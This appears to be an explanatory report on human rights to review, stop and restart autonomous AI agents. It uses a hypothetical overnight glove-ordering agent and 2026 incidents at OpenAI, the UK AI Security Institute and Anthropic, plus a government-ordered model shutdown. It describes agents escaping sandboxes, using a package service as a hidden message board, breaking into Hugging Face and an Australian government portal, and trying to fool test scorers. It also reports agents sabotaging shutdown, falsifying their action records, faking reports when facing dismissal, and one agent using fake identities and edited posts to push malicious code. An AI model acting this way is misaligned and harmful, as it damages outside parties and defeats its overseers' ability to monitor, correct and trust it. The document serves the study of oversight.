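# Human review and intervention rights over autonomous AI agents

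## What it means to review, stop and answer for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment account, with limited human involvement. Human review and intervention rights are people's powers to check what an agent has done or is about to do, to correct or stop it, and to decide whether it may run again. Regulators of trading software and driverless cars have worked with versions of these powers for years, and lawmakers have begun to write them into AI law.

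### An order for gloves

A catering wholesaler has an agent restock its warehouse overnight. The agent reads the stock records, compares prices and places orders of up to £2,500 each with suppliers the wholesaler has approved. One night it makes up a stock figure of 12 cartons of disposable gloves, when the shelves hold 1,200. Between one and four in the morning it orders 1,200 more from a small local supplier, in thirty orders of forty cartons at £60 a carton. Each order costs £2,400, which is within the limit, but the total is £72,000. The supplier's staff load their vans before dawn and postpone a care home's delivery to free the stock. At half past six the warehouse manager finds thirty confirmations in her inbox and blocks the agent's purchasing account.

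An AI agent's early mistake can grow over later steps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of a made-up inventory figure that leads to wrong reorders.

Nobody has settled what counts as an agent, but most definitions involve tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Tools also matter for control, because a language model only produces output. To order gloves, it outputs a request, and an ordinary program that holds the wholesaler's login carries the request out. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) places the stop at that program, because someone can revoke its login, close its account or cut its connection whatever the model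 produces. The warehouse manager did this when she blocked the account.

The wholesaler is the *operator*, the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its task and permissions. The software company that developed and supplied the agent is the *provider*. If it built the agent on another firm's language model, that firm is also a provider. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the wholesaler is instead a "deployer", and "operator" is an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others.

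An *affected person* is someone outside the operator whom the agent's action harms or concerns: here, the supplier's owner, who may have to take back £72,000 of gloves, and the care home's residents, who have never heard of the agent. What happened to them is an *adverse event*, meaning harm, a near miss or a breach of the agent's permitted limits that is serious enough to call for review. If the manager had woken at two and cancelled everything in time, the near miss would still have qualified. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is much narrower, covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Surplus gloves almost certainly don't meet that definition, but it includes indirect harm, so the event might qualify if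 a resident became gravely ill for lack of gloves.

A *trigger* is the fact or signal that requires or permits a review or a stop. Here it was a glance at an inbox, five and a half hours after the ordering began. An alarm on the night's total spending, set at £10,000, would have gone off at the fifth order. Checking each of the thirty orders separately would have found nothing wrong. Perez describes this as a common way for agents to fail in realistic settings, with a series of small steps that each look sensible leading the agent to do something it should not. The trigger therefore has to detect a pattern that no single step reveals.

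The manager's power to block the account is an *intervention right*, the recognised power to correct, pause or shut down an agent, or to demand that someone else do so. Her block becomes a *suspension* if it lasts until someone with authority decides that the agent may run again. That decision, with the evidence and conditions behind it, is the *restart decision*. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a lighter kind of intervention, which is temporary by design. For example, a driver halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while children walk past, and then the car carries on. Nobody has to ask first whether the car is fit to continue, as somebody must with the agent in the gloves case.

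### Before, during and after the act

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. These activities have very different effects, and the useful way to divide them is by when the person becomes involved.

When an agent needs approval before an action, it prepares the order and waits. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes according to the reviewer's input. Herrmann applies the idea to a warehouse much like the wholesaler's, where a person must be able to check an AI system's reorder and change its quantity or timing before it proceeds. Such approval can prevent the harm altogether, but only if it comes before the action.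 *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible act.

Monitoring with the power to interrupt means that the agent keeps running while a person watches it or an alarm is set to alert someone. Its value depends on how quickly the person acts and what they can still undo. Stopping the agent after the fifth glove order prevents twenty-five more but does not cancel the first five, which may already be binding contracts. IMDA lists contracts and sales among the actions that are hard to reverse because they create further obligations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says more generally that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may fail with agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

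Reviewing an agent's actions after an incident helps people find the cause, decide whether to restart the agent and establish who answers for what happened, but it comes too late to prevent the incident. For low-stakes, reversible actions, review afterwards may be enough oversight. IMDA reports how Dayos, a business software company, divides requests to its internal IT agent. About 60 per cent are password resets and similar jobs that are easy to undo. The agent completes these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as repairs to connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must sign off before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

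*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, also counts as oversight work the instructions and limits that people set before they delegate a task, and the planning they do with the agent. Limits like the wholesaler's £2,500 cap matter, but it is better to treat them as boundaries on the agent than as a form of review, because nobody looks at any particular order once a cap is in place.

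### Why nobody can approve every step

Even if approval is the only kind of oversight that reliably comes before the harm, requiring it for every step would take too much of a reviewer's time. Suppose the purchasing agent takes 4,000 steps in a night, most of them trivial: open a price list, read a stock line, compare two delivery dates. At fifteen seconds a step, a reviewer would need nearly seventeen hours to approve one night's work, and the wholesaler would be better off employing a human buyer. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the cost of effective oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent, and IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

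People who approve long runs of harmless requests stop reading them, which is a bigger problem than time. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has some of the best data on it. Users of the company's programming agent approved 97 per cent of its requests to take a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them. The 97 per cent figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of those requests were probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

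Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, so the 13.6 per cent may understate how careful an engineer would be with a live system. These caveats are less able to explain the decline over the session, which is the result that matters for an agent that takes thousands of steps.

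As users gain experience, they shift from approval towards monitoring. Anthropic's earlier study found that new users of the programming agent let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar span of experience, users went from interrupting 5 per cent of the agent's turns to interrupting around 9 per cent.

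Irreversible steps are the natural candidates for the few that a person should still approve beforehand, and they seem to be rare. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The same share of 4,000 steps is 32, few enough for a buyer to review properly. The figure should be treated with caution, because a Claude model classified the actions and about half of them were software work. An agent whose whole job is to make contracts will have a higher share.

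An order that needs approval in the morning also has to wait all night. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the software hold only that action and whatever depends on its result, and let the rest proceed. The gloves would wait while the napkins went through. Where to set the threshold remains open. Thirty orders fell below the wholesaler's threshold, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds no evidence that establishes the right one, especially for a person who supervises many agents at once.

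### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When something goes wrong, people tend to ask "who is responsible?" and mean several things by it. Responsibility, in the narrow sense, belongs to the person whose job the task is. A purchasing manager who was responsible for restocking is still responsible for it when an agent does the work. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened to a board, a customer or a regulator, and to face consequences if the explanation is poor. Liability is the legal question of who pays for the loss, or whom a court or regulator punishes.

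In the glove case these can fall on different parties. The purchasing manager was responsible for the stock. The director who approved the agent with a limit on each order but none on the night's total may have to account for what happened. The wholesaler probably owes the supplier money, since the orders came from its account, and it may try to recover some of that from the provider. How much it recovers will depend on the contracts and the country.

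Treating one of these as a substitute for the others causes problems. Suppose the wholesaler responds by having a night clerk click "approve" on every order. The clerk sees orders one at a time, cannot change the limits and cannot see the total, but the clerk's name is now on all thirty approvals. Perez calls people in this position "liability sponges", a term M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang coined in work on automated aviation, because they absorb the blame without having control. IMDA warns of the opposite outcome, in which so many parties are involved in an agent that it becomes unclear who is accountable.

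Two measures address both dangers. A *named person* is an identified individual with a stated power or duty concerning an agent, such as the power to stop it or the duty to answer to a regulator. An *accountability chain* is a record linking an agent's action to the agent's operator, its provider and the named persons who answer for it. Neither measure helps much if the named person lacks the power to carry out the duty, as the clerk did.

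### Six questions about any stop

For each of the eight cases that follow, we ask the same six questions. Four come from Perez, who argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes a legal and institutional problem sound like an engineering one.

*What can technically be stopped?* Blocking the purchasing account prevents new orders, but it doesn't cancel orders already sent or stop a second agent from booking the transport. Some agents may also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Those scenarios were artificial, and in a more realistic test by other researchers the rate was nearer 16 per cent. Either rate is high enough to support Perez's conclusion that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter.

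*Who may stop it?* Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, but sometimes nobody does so in time. Perez recounts an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when riders passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before an employee pressed the button. The man died ten days later. An agent might also obey the wrong person. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

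*What evidence is enough?* Five confirmations for the same item at half past one might have been a sensible response to a flu outbreak, but thirty at half past six look like strong evidence of an error. Waiting for stronger evidence avoids needless stops but delays the necessary ones. Evidence from the agent may also be unreliable. Perez mentions tests in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports and overwrote the original data.

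The supplier's dispatcher may have been the first person to think an order for 1,200 cartons of gloves was odd. She knew the wholesaler's usual order better than anyone else awake at that hour, but she had no number to call and no right to have the agent paused.

The two further questions arise once the agent has stopped. *Who decides on restart?* Perez discusses the conditions for reopening, though not as one of his four questions, and finds that none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully explains when operation may resume. Before restarting the agent, the wholesaler should at least have an explanation of the false stock figure and a working limit on the night's total. The purchasing manager has empty shelves to fill and is under pressure to approve a restart too early.

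Somebody must answer for the gloves, and also for the stop, which can fail, come too late or be a mistake. If the warehouse manager had blocked the agent over a genuine bulk order, the wholesaler might have run out of stock on its busiest day. A manager who expects to be blamed for a mistaken stop but not for waiting has good reason to wait.

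## The 2026 agent breaches at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

In June and July 2026, AI agents that two organisations were testing or using internally broke into, or tried to break into, outside computer systems. Agents at OpenAI compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. OpenAI was both operator and provider of its agents, while in the British case AISI was the operator and Anthropic the provider.

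### Hugging Face stops an intruder it cannot identify

In July, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment designed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity, because a filtered model would not show its full ability.

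According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents escaped on 8 July through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and used them to work their way into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines.

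Hugging Face detected the intrusion and blocked it without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its analysts counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, as The Decoder reported, and the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, described an agent that "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do, according to Fortune (July 2026).

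Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials and clean its own machines without knowing the source of the breach, but it couldn't stop the agents, and the evaluations at OpenAI kept running. OpenAI learned of the incident and, on 17 July, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether any OpenAI data had leaked. On 19 July agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and set off a security alarm. Investigators at OpenAI saw no link with Hugging Face at first. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

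Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Its own evidence also included the address of an OpenAI server, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) builds a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August and picks this exchange as his favourite detail.

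OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first account, published on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The August report suggests that this gave the team too much credit. The alarm of 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI now treats as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. The connection emerged only when the two companies compared credentials. OpenAI would probably have reached Hugging Face anyway, because it made contact about the credentials before it knew of the link, but it made that contact a week after the break-in had ended.

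### The decision to let the run continue

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. During training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the package service, which was not meant for communication. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the service.

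A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, after agents scanned the research network. Responders made a largely correct diagnosis, tracing the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised against stopping the run, saying it was unnecessary.

The alarm worked, people reviewed it within a day, and they understood a good deal of what they saw, so the failure is hard to blame on a missing trigger or a lack of information. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One plausible reason is that staff get used to explaining away alarms about hacking, because an evaluation of hacking ability is bound to produce them. If so, the responders needed a rule about which kinds of activity end a run even when the run is supposed to involve attacks.

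The agents kept flooding the package service with requests until it crashed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders to another alarm found an unauthorised administrator account. This time OpenAI stopped its cyber evaluations. It took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials, then blocked the paths they had used and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, the software's maker. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

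The decision to restart on 7 July was a poor one in hindsight. OpenAI had fixed the holes it knew about, but the agents still tended to look for new ones. Some of the research agents had been through training during the weeks when the message board and the improvised internet access existed. The day after the restart, agents found a new way to leave notes and another flaw they could escape through.

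The August report acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed, or did not see why it mattered. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, and its existence was directly relevant to the restart.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the August report as an account of warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response. This hindsight defence is reasonable for the odd notes of early May but much weaker for 27 June and 5 July, when staff had the evidence.

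OpenAI attributes these decisions to unnamed "on-call response staff", "incident responders" and "leaders". The July account lists OpenAI as its author. It quotes only one person, Hugging Face's chief executive Clem Delangue, who thanks OpenAI for its collaboration.

### Shutting down a model and its copies

After OpenAI made the connection, it stopped the evaluation sooner than it stopped the model. On 20 July it ended the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked any further runs. It disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July staff reported that every workload using the family of research models was down. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model most responsible and of models derived from it.

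On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The next day it found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which was still running with little traffic. A large developer keeps many versions of a model in many places, and although OpenAI owned all of them and wanted them off, it needed nine days from the first shutdown to find the last one. An operator that rents a model would have less to search, but it could not know whether the provider had shut down every version.

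OpenAI says it will re-enable models one workload at a time, under conditions covering their environment, network access, prompts, and human monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations. The conditions are sensible, but they don't specify who decides whether a workload has met them. OpenAI's July account says the company was briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls, and promises to take the completed review to that committee and to its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. The AI Kill Switch bill, which followed, raises the question of whether a government should be able to make them.

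OpenAI also argues that its normal safeguards would have prevented much of this. In a test it built afterwards, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The automated reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is evidence that the oversight tools work, and that OpenAI had these tools but ran its most dangerous agents without them because it wanted to measure what those agents could do.

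### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out that their data was incomplete.

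The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It needed the models because there was too much material for three people to read. The investigators say they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

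OpenAI's first account said the models went after test solutions in Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues' main correction was that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They had already worked out how to generate the answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they got them, so they looked for a way to fool it. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

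Why agents break in affects what the operator should fix before restarting them. If they break in to steal answers, moving the answers somewhere safer helps. If they break in to tamper with the grading because a task is impossible, the operator has to fix the tasks and should expect agents to target the next scorer too.

The investigators also found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they assessed contained some successful falsification, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases they saw were small. Even so, anyone reviewing an agent after an incident should check its transcript against a separate record that the agent cannot write to, such as network logs.

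OpenAI kept considerable control over the exercise. It set the dates, could remove any non-public information, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. An August article in Fortune (2026) gives the permitted period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators say it ran from 26 June, but that virtually all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They also say that OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

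More importantly, the investigators did not cover the training incidents in May, the takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, or OpenAI's own investigation and repair plans. They neither saw the company's technical report before it came out nor checked its claims. They examined the agents' conduct, not the staff's. The account of why the run continued on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI, which says it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

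Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that a report could discourage other companies from letting investigators in. They say this concern affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has urged independent root-cause investigations of agent misbehaviour, according to The Decoder. An investigation that depends on the company's invitation seems unlikely to be fully independent.

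### Eighty-three days to a public inbox

On 28 July OpenAI reported that its review had so far found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face compromise, but it listed smaller cases. Agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and into a few more during other evaluations. OpenAI staff were searching through what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and by 12 August they had found a break-in at an Australian government agency.

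The agent responsible was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which is run by the agency Services Australia. The hack happened on 18 June in California, which was the early hours of 19 June in eastern Australia.

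Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages document most of what followed. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released them through parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out the sequence of events. Dates in the table are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
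| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the weakness is real | 87 |
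| 15 September | They confirm it | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies learn of the incident | 92 |
| 23 November | The government releases the documents | 157 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. It then waited at least another 29 days to tell the agency, and during that time it published its long technical report on Hugging Face. When it did tell the agency, it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public and called the matter a "security vulnerability", although the email explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. The email also said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting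 evidence.

Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours. Formal testing did not begin until after the weekend. On the Monday, the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives an "initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability.

Some of this caution was reasonable, because an agency that receives tips from strangers has to check them before it alarms a prime minister. But confirmation took five of the nine days, and the news took roughly four more to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The sender and the claim that an AI model had broken in were grounds for escalating the email at once, whether or not the technical details proved correct.

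A statutory reporting deadline, like the one in the EU AI Act, might have shortened the wait, depending on when it started to run. OpenAI would have missed almost any deadline counted from the break-in before it knew it had something to report. A deadline counted from when OpenAI documented the incident would have given the company a strong reason to write in August, but also some reason to delay the documentation. Neither deadline would have shortened the nine days inside the government.

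The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, took the matter up with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese complained about both the delay and the way OpenAI had made contact. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information to help their investigations. The released messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready, which suggests the two sides had no agreed plan for telling the public.

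Altman comes closest to being a named individual on OpenAI's side of this case, and only because a prime minister approached him. The security team signed off collectively on the notice to Services Australia. McDonald's name is on the record because a senator asked for the documents. In June, when the only visible sign was some odd traffic on a statistics website, an affected person had no chain of accountability to follow.

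Australia responded with a taskforce to investigate the breach, a rapid review by government agencies of AI-related cyber incidents, and plans for AI safety legislation in 2027. The taskforce will also consider whether anyone committed a criminal offence. That will be awkward because the agent was told to research medical spending, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have asked it to break into anything. Albanese's complaint suggests that the planned law could include a simpler duty to tell the right people promptly. For that to work, the government would need a contact point that someone monitors at night and a person with authority to call the prime minister's office.

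### A government tester and its supplier

AISI found its own incident much sooner. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models while it investigated.

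AISI's one-hour response compares very well with OpenAI's record, but it began on the fourth day of the unsanctioned activity, which had started on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time.

In the evaluation, agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

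In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant. Those people were outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test.

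AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape from anything. With the developers' agreement, it had also turned off the filters against misuse. AISI accepts that it failed to revisit the decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary.

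As operator, AISI took responsibility for containing and monitoring the agents and for giving them solvable tasks. Before publishing its report on 4 August, a week after the alarm, it told GitHub what had happened, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users it had dealt with. AISI promised tighter network controls and live monitoring that can block an action, and it now requires a positive reason for granting internet access. Its account refers to teams throughout and does not name anyone who approved the access or is accountable for approving it.

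In its first response, Anthropic committed to very little, telling reporters that the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). On 30 July, it had already disclosed three cases of its own in which Claude models got into real systems during tests built by an outside partner, where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

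By 31 August Anthropic was accepting more responsibility. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes both its own cases and AISI's to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Those two faults are the provider's responsibility, because an operator can restrict a model but cannot retrain it.

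Anthropic had also suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- Every prompt states what is off limits, as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, while "you do not have internet access" is not, because a model that finds itself online may conclude that the internet is fake.
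- A monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person and ends the run if the agent leaves its permitted scope.

This restart has the clearest published conditions of any in these incidents. It also shows that a provider that controls access to the model can have a real intervention right over an operator. The weakness is that Anthropic both wrote the conditions and decided when testing could resume, at a time when it needed the test results.

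On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI (2026) did not use the model's faults to excuse its own, and insisted that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In the technical paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers.

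A replay is a simulation, so a model that dismisses its targets as simulated is sometimes correct. The researchers say evaluators should still count the behaviour as important evidence of a fault, because the model gives bad reasons for its conclusion.

Many monitoring systems look for signs of trouble in an agent's reasoning, as do people who review transcripts afterwards. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own earlier incidents, those that read the reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because they, too, accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The live monitors that block actions reliably caught the incidents. A reviewer deciding whether to stop an agent should therefore give more weight to its actions, such as uploading code to a public site, than to its explanation.

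Anthropic, like OpenAI, had to correct its first account. In July it had described its own cases as closer to operational failures because the models believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation because what the models had written about themselves was not strong enough evidence for it. Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which came to light while staff were assembling material for METR. Both companies were trying to disclose quickly, which is a good reason to publish early, but the corrections are a good reason not to base a restart on the first explanation.

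The terms of outside review improved over the summer. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks to review Anthropic's four incidents, with an option to extend. METR may read transcripts from beyond the incident dates and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and a fixed window. The agreement does not cover the test at AISI. AISI said in August that it also intended to bring in METR and was still settling the scope.

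### The data protection regulator's enquiries

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had so far chosen their own investigators. On 3 August, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, told Reuters that it was aware of the hacking incidents and was monitoring developments closely. By 8 October it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests and deployments of agents, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). It also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents.

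An enquiry is milder than a formal investigation. The ICO has a formal investigation open into xAI over its Grok chatbot, but has not announced one over the agents. Its remit covers only personal data. That plausibly includes data about the software maintainers whom the agent at AISI looked up and tried to deceive, and perhaps about the Hugging Face users whose credentials OpenAI's agents used. It doesn't extend to whether OpenAI should have stopped its run on 27 June.

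Still, the ICO can question a company without being invited to, and it has also questioned a government body. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". Somebody must therefore answer for what the agent does with people's data. In OpenAI's case that is one company, but in AISI's test one organisation supplied the model and another gave it internet access, and the principle alone does not settle how they should divide the blame.

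## Government power to stop a model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That night Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, which also halted any agent running on them. The department relied on export law because Congress had never given it a power to stop an AI model. Two proposals would create one. The AI Kill Switch bill (H.R. 9917) would give the power to a cabinet secretary, while a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the government to go to a judge first.

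### From a warning to a worldwide shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems, and Fable 5 went to the public. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

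Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from unnamed sources. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. Digital Today, relaying Politico, reports that officials first asked for voluntary withdrawal within 24 hours. In both accounts, the shutdown came about a day after Amazon's warning.

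The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. To be sure of complying, it had to turn the models off for Americans too. A provider can stop access selectively only if it has already built the controls to do so.

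### The legal basis

Export controls limit what US companies may send abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company through a private "is informed" letter, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

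Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), quotes an export control expert who believed the department had never used the first power before.

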